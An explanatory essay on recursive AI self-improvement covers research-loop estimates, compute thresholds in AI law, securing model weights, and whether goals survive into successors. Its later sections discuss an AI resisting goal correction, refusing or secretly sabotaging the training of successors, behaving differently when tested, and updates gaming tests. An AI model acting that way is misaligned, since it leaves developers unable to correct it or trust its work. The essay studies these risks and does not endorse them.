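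A data limit might therefore slow some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the loop to speed up. AI could improve quickly at software, mathematics and chip-level optimisation while its ability to run a hospital improved at about the usual rate. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. This unevenness might not last, though, since a narrow system could discover a way to learn new subjects from very little data, which would make the shortage matter much less.

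### What the estimates say

Nobody can observe a and b directly, but researchers can estimate their ratio. If A has grown at a steady rate while R was growing too, the benefit of extra effort must have just balanced the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In symbols, a × (growth of R) = b × (growth of A), so

a/b = growth of A ÷ growth of R

A ratio above 1 means the loop would accelerate once AI did the research. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought applied this method to several kinds of software, estimated a range from 1 to 4, and concluded that an explosion was plausible. Davidson and Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. A study of computer chess found 0.83. The two cases above have ratios of 1.25 and 0.83, so published estimates support both.

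The ratio depends mostly on how fast one thinks software has been improving. The table divides six estimates of yearly progress, which Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues report, by the growth in AI companies' staff, which Tadepalli puts at about 2.4-fold a year. (Because growth compounds, the division uses logarithms.)

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Implied a/b |
|---|---|---|
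| Language-model training, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 0.1 |
| Training compute to reach a fixed score at classifying images | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Training compute to reach a fixed performance, 231 language models | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Compute to *run* open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| All software behind language models (2025) | 3.5× | 1.5 |
| All software behind language models (Epoch AI, 2026) | 10× | 2.7 |

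The ratios are rough and probably too high, since staff isn't the only input to research. If research chips also count, and chips and staff both triple each year, every ratio in the table falls by about a fifth, which puts three of the six below 1. The individual estimates are also uncertain. For the 231 language models, the time it took for the required compute to halve could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

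Tadepalli combined four of these measurements into a central ratio of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. He also thinks the usual equation is too simple, because it treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

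His own version divides research into many tasks and sets two conditions. AI has to get cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only humans can do has to shrink quickly enough. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. The company also has to spread the same chips over more work if AI learns new tasks without getting cheaper.

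To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He calculated that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining work. This gave returns of 3.45, well above the 1 needed for the second condition. Both conditions held in 49% of his 200,000 simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it is only the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about how fast AI is getting cheaper to run accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. His equation also leaves out experiment compute, so his results aren't evidence against Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck.

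Cunningham and colleagues instead asked how much each improvement in AI helps the people who use it for research. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Data from past models suggest that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If a/b is 1, as they roughly estimate, those 4.5 points must also double research effort, or the next doubling of efficiency will take longer. Each point would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%.

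They then compared this with experience at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, that is 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required about a ninefold gain. They concluded that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration but has been getting stronger.

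The 9% figure is uncertain. The reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a faster engineer doesn't raise research effort by the same amount when experiments are also scarce. Both would make the true figure lower. But the twelvefold gain in METR's later staff polls would imply 17% per point if the model in question were 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 13% if it were 20 points ahead. Those polls are too weak to show that the loop has crossed the threshold, though they do show that the conclusion of September 2026 could easily change.

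AI research can also speed up a good deal without being self-sustaining. Anthropic's progress may well have doubled in pace while companies kept adding chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding them.

### How it could still be quick

Companies are unlikely to stop adding chips soon. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or about elevenfold over two years. Better AI also brings in money for more chips. Assuming fixed compute is reasonable for a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, but over two years it overstates the bottleneck. Growth could still slow if the money runs out, or if governments or local opposition obstruct it. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

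The chips that train a model can also run a huge number of copies of it. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. In the time it took to train DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, the same chips could generate about 44 trillion, if they worked equally efficiently. If the run lasted two months and a human researcher thinks the equivalent of 100,000 tokens a day, the copies would do as much thinking as about 7 million researchers. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, and 7 million copies of V3 couldn't replace 7 million good researchers. Still, a company that trained a model as good as its researchers could have the equivalent of an enormous research staff as soon as the run finished. How much the copies could achieve would depend on how many experiments they needed, because the experiments would compete with them for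 the same chips.

A training run of several weeks doesn't rule out a takeoff within a year or two either. Seventeen six-week runs fit in two years, and if each made the software 1.5 times better, the total gain would be about a thousandfold. Software that improves threefold a year improves by only 1.14 times in six weeks, so research would have to go about three times as fast as that and keep it up, even as ideas got harder to find. That's demanding but not absurd, given that METR thinks one company has already doubled its pace.

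The objection weakens if a model finds a way to train with far less data and compute. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming card could be enough, the first such discovery would remove most of the dependence on data and chips at once. The code would then be the seed, and takeoff could be fast in the original sense of days to months. A company could repeat the whole process in days on chips it already had, and competitors might have no warning. On current evidence this is the least likely possibility, because no small, general learner has come close to matching a large model, but none of the bottlenecks in this section would prevent it.

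If the weights are the seed, each round of improvement takes little time and compute, as it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL, so takeoff could start fast. But the gains in most such experiments have levelled off, so in this case a spurt of improvement over days or weeks seems more likely than a continued rise to far greater ability.

If the seed is the whole pipeline, takeoff can't be faster than the pipeline can train, test and deploy new models. A takeoff in days or weeks is therefore very unlikely, but one in a year or two remains possible if a/b is comfortably above 1 and experiments don't have to grow with the models. If a/b is below 1, or if thinking can't replace experiments, AI would still improve quickly as long as companies kept buying chips, but the feedback loop wouldn't accelerate on its own.

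## What changes for securing and regulating AI?

Outsiders who want to supervise or slow an AI company's work need something they can find. A cluster of thousands of chips is fairly easy to find, a file of weights is harder, and a few pages of code are nearly impossible. Today's AI laws therefore work best if the seed is the whole pipeline.

### Counting operations

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives several reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them. Regulators can measure and verify how much computing a company does. A handful of companies also dominate several steps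 in making the chips, which gives governments a few points at which to influence who gets them.

Legislators have set thresholds for training compute. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission text), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", which according to the European Commission include loss of control over the model. The provider can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but only after someone has noticed the model.

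The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

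The training runs and estimates from earlier sections fall on both sides of the EU's line, though none of them reaches California's:

| | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| nanochat, $100 version | 3.8 × 10^19 | 260,000 times lower |
| Byrnes's guess for a human-level program | 2 × 10^22 | 500 times lower |
| Another estimate of a human lifetime's learning | 3 × 10^23 | 33 times lower |
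| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 times lower |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times higher |

Counting operations has a great practical advantage over testing a model's abilities, because a company can do it before training starts, by multiplying 6 × N × D. But the count is only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek-V3 competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, even though its count is below the EU's threshold.

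The size of a single training run can also be a misleading guide to a company's resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final run. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A regulator who tracked chips would have noticed DeepSeek, but one who looked only for very large runs might not have.

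The level of ability that a fixed threshold corresponds to also changes over time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^24 in a little over two years and 10^23 in about four and a half. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and it mentions better algorithms as a reason. The threshold has to rise as companies build bigger clusters if it is meant to single out the few most advanced models, but it has to fall if it is meant to catch every model with some dangerous ability. A falling threshold will eventually cover university departments and small firms.

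If the pipeline is the seed, training compute also leaves out much of the relevant work. Both laws count the operations that went into a particular model, but not the thousands of small experiments that came before it or the work of the agents that wrote its training code. A regulator could therefore know about every successor and still not know whether the cycle was speeding up. METR's assessment of Anthropic measured that more directly, but only because Anthropic let METR see internal data.

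Still, a large training run gives a government time to act. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 1,300 chips three months. In that time, a government could ask questions and, if it had authority over the data centre, stop the run.

### Guarding the weights

If the weights are the seed, most of what is worth stealing is in one file. DeepSeek-V3's weights would fit on a portable drive.

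In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack on a file of model weights. They proposed five levels of security, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. Defenders have one big advantage because a company can choose where to keep the file. From the second level up, the weights stay only on servers, so an attacker gains much less from stealing or infecting a laptop.

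The size of the weights also helps protect them. If a data centre limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, copying out V3's weights would take almost eight days, whereas all of nanochat's code would take a third of a second. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, partly for this reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take the sort of precautions found at the lowest levels, which don't stop a determined state.

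Some developers publish their weights, so no one needs to steal them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls publishing irreversible, because a company can't recall a file the way it can close a customer's account. The paper also acknowledges that publishing lets independent researchers examine the model. Absolute Zero and SEAL were possible partly because Alibaba had released its Qwen weights. Anyone else can run similar self-improvement experiments, and no company can shut them down.

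Open release also limits how much good security can achieve. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap is still that short, perfectly securing a dangerous closed model would give the world about three months before anyone could download a similar one. The gap may be larger for some abilities, and some developers may decide not to release a model they consider dangerous.

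A developer can also copy ability from a company's product by distilling a stronger model's answers into a cheaper model. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train several much smaller Qwen and Llama models. This made them far better at mathematics without using R1's weights. A company can watch for customers who collect answers on a huge scale, but it can't hide the answers altogether because it sells them.

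EU guidelines partly address this problem. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a distilled model's total includes the computing used to train the original model as well as the computing used in the distillation. A small model can therefore have the same regulatory status as a large one. But to apply the rule, a regulator has to know which model produced the answers used in the distillation.

The rules for people who modify an existing model leave a larger gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that would be 1.1 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's own further training on 1.5 million examples probably used far less. At 1,000 tokens per example, one pass through them takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, a ten-thousandth of the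 original run. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains required no training compute, because it changed only the scaffold. The one-third rule spares thousands of small businesses pointless paperwork, but if a little extra training can make a model much more capable, that modification will fall below the threshold.

A thief with the weights still needs hardware to run them. Holding V3's weights in memory takes at least nine 80-gigabyte chips, so one copy needs a server or two, which a small company could afford. Running it on a large scale would take far more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of that size, which could hold only about 227 copies, though each copy can handle many requests at once.

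The thief would also struggle to train a successor. The weights reveal part of the model's design, but the thief would still need the corpus, the practice tasks, the graders, the chips and the rest of the staff's knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. This distinction will probably matter less as models get better at research, because a thief could use a stolen model that is good enough at research to work on rebuilding the pipeline.

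### When the valuable part is an idea

Methods are much harder to keep secret than weights. A method may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who has used it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack, and many don't involve breaking into a computer. The experts they consulted considered exploiting people and sloppy procedures highly feasible, even for weak attackers. Some pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak in a conversation at a party.

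The protections become drastic at the higher levels:

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Ordinary good practice, with access on a need-to-know basis |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal staff | Separate compartments for different ideas, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
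| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, no AI coding assistants on outside servers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site |

These levels rest on the judgement of 20 experts, mostly gathered around a workshop in May 2025, not on measurements of what works. The experts largely agreed that the upper levels would be expensive and disruptive, but disagreed about whether the ideas were worth the expense and disruption. Researchers make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and compartments prevent that. Secrecy also hinders outside supervision. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, it protected its methods from competitors but also kept the evidence from the public.

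Even perfect secrecy only delays the spread of an ability, because other people eventually find the same methods or better ones. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given ability costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training a network to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more ability, so the biggest spender can do more too. Pilz and colleagues took both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applies them to data. When data efficiency improves, a developer with d examples can do as well as somebody who previously had more than d, which makes AI more practical in subjects where examples are scarce.

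Suppose training gets g times cheaper each year, and a small developer has 1/m of the leader's budget. If both use the same methods, the small developer reaches any given ability later by

delay = log m ÷ log g years

Better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given capability about threefold a year, and cheaper hardware brings that to roughly fourfold. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is about 3.3 years behind, and one with a ten-thousandth is about 6.6 years behind. The delay grows if the leader keeps raising its spending or doesn't share its methods, and shrinks if the leader's weights leak.

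The largest developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, and everybody else has a few years to prepare for its spread. Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising those developers addresses the worst risks, "at least for a time". Governments can require them to test for dangerous abilities and share what they find. The developers can also use their better models for defence, for instance to find security flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But in some fields, probably including biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that having the better model isn't enough.

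The same formula shows why a much better learning algorithm would be hard to govern. If somebody published code that made training a thousand times cheaper, every developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget could immediately match the leader's previous capabilities. At a fourfold improvement each year, that spread would normally take five years. The leader could also use the code to pull further ahead, but if its previous best model was already dangerous, all those developers could now build one just as dangerous.

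### Limits on research

Policies aimed at this case restrict research as well as computing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Much of the design concerns verification, because the parties wouldn't trust one another. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

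The ban on research is meant to protect the limit on training. If algorithms keep improving, a cap that is safe this year will allow a dangerous model a few years later, and the chips that inspectors don't monitor will become enough to train one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also from MIRI, includes among its options a ban on specific lines of research and rules against using AI models to speed up AI research. Such rules could matter a lot now that models write most of the code at some laboratories. The same paper suggests that limits on computing might delay dangerous AI by decades even without restrictions on research, and that inspectors might be able to leave home computers alone. Both possibilities depend on training continuing to need a lot of chips.

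Such a ban would be hard to write. Many advances in nanochat's code take only a few lines, and the mathematics behind them is also useful in medicine, engineering and research on making AI safe. A narrow ban would miss methods nobody has thought of yet, which matter most if the seed is short code, while a broad one would stop much harmless work and give officials wide discretion over what scientists may study.

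A ban would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they would have to search private computers to check what someone is trying out on a few graphics cards. A ban could drive researchers to work in secret, so that nobody outside would see a breakthrough coming. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of encryption software under rules written for weapons. The software spread anyway, and a federal court held that the rules violated the right to free speech.

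A limit on computing alone might encourage the discovery it is supposed to guard against, because companies that can't make progress by adding chips have a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer. But researchers need chips to test ideas, and Gundlach's results suggest that most of the gains so far came from methods that help mainly at large scale. If that continues, a cap on training would slow much of the dangerous research by itself, and the difficult job of policing ideas would be smaller than it looks.

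Steven Byrnes doubts that any of this will help much. If he is right about how little computing a brain-like program needs, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once the method was known. Knowing where all the big data centres are and what code they run would help governments only slightly. He thinks the important work is done by researchers playing with toy models and publishing papers, and that governments are so unlikely to regulate this that there is little point in discussing it. He also worries that campaigns against large language models make it easy for people working on alternatives to present their research as the safe option, when he considers it more dangerous.

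Byrnes's pessimism depends on his estimate of how much computing a brain-like program would need. The higher estimates, from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, would put its training close to today's thresholds or above them, and large clusters would still be worth monitoring. On his own figures, the only way to slow development deliberately is for a single group to be far ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for testing. He expects the resulting delay to last months at best.

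## Can a self-improving system carry its goals into its successor?

Guarding weights and counting chips can delay a successor but don't affect its goals. The early plan for seed AI relied on the AI to preserve its own goals. If the programmers gave it good goals at the start, the plan assumed it would keep them through every rewrite, because losing them would be bad by the standards it already had.

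### Goals that programmers write

Yudkowsky (2001) set out the plan in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and continues to do so however far its abilities surpass theirs. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since the AI would outgrow it. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, so safety would depend on the programmers designing its goal system well.

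The programmers didn't have to list the right action for every situation. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI controlling traffic needs the goal of preventing accidents, and can then find out which side to use. He also wanted a Friendly AI to be sensitive to what its programmers intended, so that a mistake in their wording wouldn't bind it forever.

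Yudkowsky later used a story about Gandhi to illustrate why goals should last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. By the same reasoning, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep its present motives. This requires the mind to predict what a change will do to its goals, and to care about what happens afterwards.

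The argument works just as well for bad goals. If the programmers made a mistake that the AI didn't regard as a mistake, it would have the same reason to refuse their correction as Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

### A machine that waits for a proof

The Gödel machine turns the Gandhi argument into a program. As Schmidhuber (2003) describes it in *Gödel Machines*, it begins with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. A typical choice for u is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, T:

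u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and gives each one time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance. In the tenth round, a program with probability 1/8 gets 2^10/8 = 128 steps, and in the next round it gets 256.
2. Each program proposes a replacement for the machine's code and builds a proof line by line. It can add only axioms, valid consequences of earlier lines, and readings of the machine's own memory, so it can't produce an invalid proof.
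3. The machine checks whether the last line is a "target theorem". This states that u will be higher if the machine switches to the replacement at a certain time than if it carries on as it is.
4. If so, and if that time hasn't passed, the machine switches. The replacement may then overwrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher.

Carrying on includes looking for better replacements, so the machine won't accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one later. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The machine doesn't always need to calculate either utility. For example, it may be able to approve a subroutine that runs twice as fast just by showing that the time saved over a lifetime exceeds the time spent on the change.

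The machine evaluates every new program with its old utility function, so it won't adopt different goals unless the old ones favour that. But the proof only concerns the formula the designers wrote. If that formula rewards the wrong thing, the machine will keep pursuing it however many times it rewrites itself.

The machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, and says that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong about engineering, where people adopt most improvements because they work in tests. Nearly everything in deep learning came about that way, and the Darwin Gödel Machine got its results by dropping the proofs.

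### Trusting a reasoner as strong as yourself

A faster subroutine is easy to approve because it does the same thing as the old one, but a new reasoner is harder to approve because its value lies in reaching conclusions that the old one hasn't reached. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents approve similar ones in turn, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor.

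Suppose an agent acts only when a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference, proves that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't go through all the successor's future actions in advance, but it knows that each will come with a proof in T. To conclude that they will all be safe, it needs to prove this for every action b:

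if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe

T can't prove this, though it looks trivial. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that if a system of this kind proves "if T proves P, then P", it also proves P. So if T proved the line above for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

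The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs are reliable, and so on. An agent with T₁₀₀ can trust a successor with T₉₉, but each generation has to be weaker than the last, whereas a self-improving system is supposed to get stronger. The hundredth successor is left with T₀ and can't approve another agent that uses T₀.

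Letting an agent trust its future selves for no reason causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examine in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a dilemma, in which agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning, but put things off forever if they trust them for no reason.

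The obstacle limits what an agent can prove, but an agent may not need a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise replaces full certification with approximate trust over a limited period. Löb's theorem therefore allows for a successor with the same goals but rules out one kind of certainty about it, and this limit matters more if a single mistake would be permanent.

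### Goals that training produces

All of this work assumes that the system's goal is written down somewhere the system can read it. A language model's training code contains a formula for the loss or the reward, but the formula only determines how the weights change. The network may end up pursuing something else that was correlated with high reward during training.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives an example from an experiment with a simple game. The program earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. The researchers then put the trained program in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the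 intended one in training but differs from it in other settings.

Copying the reward formula into a successor's training code therefore doesn't copy the goals. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same formula. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, so it is an improvement by the formula, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

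An exact copy of the weights keeps whatever goals they contain, but the copy is no more capable than the original. A faster way to multiply matrices that gives the same results also preserves the goals. A new scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, though different instructions and tools can change what the whole system does. Further training is more difficult because it makes a model more capable by changing the same weights that hold its goals. To check in advance that the goals will survive, somebody would have to know how the network represents them, which may be about as hard as understanding the network.

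A more capable AI might be able to carry its goals into its successor. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI may one day understand and edit its own weights, or design a more comprehensible AI to replace itself. Goal preservation could then work much as it was supposed to in 2001. But the AI would preserve the goals that training happened to give it, which might not be the ones its developers wanted.

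Until then, developers have to rely on tests. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) showed that no automatic test can be right about every update. Let V be any program that always reaches a verdict. Somebody can write an update that runs V on its own code, then fails at its task if V accepts it and succeeds if V rejects it, so V is wrong either way. In Legg's theorem, flipping a predictor's guesses defeats it for much the same reason. A randomised test can't keep its chance of error below a third on every update either.

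Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the proof methods are old. Few real updates contain a copy of their own examiner, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often a sensible test will go wrong. However, a model that detects a test and behaves differently outside it would be fairly close to the contrived case.

Their other result seems more relevant to ordinary practice. If a test has a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a program can check them all and reliably find one that scores better on the test. But a series of such updates can keep raising the test score while the true score falls. Suppose that 1,000 situations matter and the test covers 100 of them. If each update fixes one situation on the test and breaks two outside it, 30 updates raise the test score by 30 and lower the true score by 30. A system's goals could drift in the same way, because the situations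 where a wrong goal does the most harm are often too rare or too dangerous to include in a test.

### Would an AI refuse to build a successor?

Salib concludes that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to. A more capable AI with different goals threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons that it threatens people. The two may want the same resources for different purposes, and the builder would probably lose. (He notes that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here. The argument requires only that the AI acts as if it had goals.)

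An AI couldn't safely experiment on itself and undo the bad changes either. In a discussion of his argument, Salib pointed out that a version whose goals had drifted would want to keep its new goals, so it wouldn't agree to change back. The AI would have to predict the drift before making the change, and he doubted that it could unless it had learned to interpret its own weights.

Whether the AI pauses depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor with its own goals. It pauses at some point if it recognises the danger before it can align a successor, but never needs to if it learns alignment first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so he predicts that progress would level off for a while around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AIs could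 resist an arms race more successfully than people have, because cooperation may be easier for programs.

That prediction could fail in several ways. A model might understand the argument and still not act on it, because training gave it no strong preferences about what happens after it finishes a task. If some AIs hold back and others don't care about the risk, the careless ones will overtake the rest. An AI with a very simple goal might also find it easier to align its successor, since it would have less to preserve, and there is no reason to expect simple goals to be good ones.

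An AI could also avoid much of the danger by running more copies of itself or getting faster chips. Salib replies that a copy may be a rival. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so a system that bends metal might learn to value the metal that it bends itself, and its copy would then value the metal that the copy bends. He adds that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended, and that a mind running thousands of times faster might develop new priorities. These things could happen, but they seem much less threatening to the original AI than a newly trained successor with unknown goals. The risk from a short round of further training is probably in between, since it starts from the same weights and may change them only slightly.

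The biggest problem for the prediction is that the AI may not get to decide whether to build a successor. At present, people decide to train new models and direct existing ones to help. An AI's reluctance would matter only if it refused or deliberately did the work badly. Developers could respond to an open refusal by training it away or using another model. Secret sabotage would be harder to deal with, and would be a serious loss of control even if it slowed AI progress.

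### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model that helps train another may unintentionally pass on some of its character. The obvious way is through text it writes for the new model to imitate, but people can read that and remove what they don't like. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a less visible way, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a prompt gives a "teacher" model some trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers, in which the trait never appears. The researchers train a "student" model on this data, and afterwards the student sometimes has the trait too. It may show the trait even when nobody asks for its favourite animal, for example by beginning an answer with "Purrfect!"

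Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Another group found it in one of Google's small Gemma models.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting point, and a short calculation suggests why. It is simplest when a small change d to the weights, and not a prompt, gives the teacher its trait. Let g be the slope of the network's output with respect to its weights for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d. Training the student to match it, with a squared-error loss and a small step size η, moves the student's weights by

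η (g·d) g

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change d is η (g·d)², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves the distance along d unchanged. If the two networks started out differently, the same adjustment has no particular relation to the teacher's trait. The calculation doesn't show how strongly the student will pick up any given trait.

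The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that, like SEAL's, trains only a small set of add-on weights. If the paper is right, a company that retrains all the weights may see much less subliminal learning. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the results for its models depend on LoRA.

Companies mostly train new base models from fresh random weights, so an old model and its successor usually don't share a starting point. Subliminal learning is therefore a bigger concern when a company repeatedly updates one base model with data that its earlier versions generated. These experiments cover only one way a model can influence its successor. A model that grades attempts can reward answers like its own, and one that filters the corpus or writes practice tasks helps determine what the successor learns about.

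### Correcting goals that nobody can read

With a coded goal system, the programmers could have read and edited the goals. But they would have had to either finish before the AI could protect its goals or make it welcome corrections. A fast takeoff would have left them very little time for either.

In deep learning, developers get another chance to correct a model's goals each time they train a new base model. The old model has no readable list of goals to copy into the new one. Developers can change the corpus, the practice tasks and the graders, and they can keep the old weights in case the new model is worse. They can't read the new weights to find out whether the correction worked, so they have to infer it from behaviour in tests. If they reuse graders that encouraged a bad habit in one model, they will probably encourage it in the next.

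On balance, this probably makes correction easier as long as people control the training runs and can check the results independently. Developers can replace a model they don't understand, whereas a visible goal would help little if the AI no longer let anyone change it. But the advantage shrinks as models take over more of the pipeline. If the old model writes the practice tasks, grades the answers and reviews the test results, a flaw in it could affect all three, and a new run would no longer be an independent check. Salib's argument would also apply to corrections, since a model that objected to a successor with different goals would object to a corrected one. To benefit from starting again, developers would need to keep some of the data and grading independent of the old model, which would slow them down.
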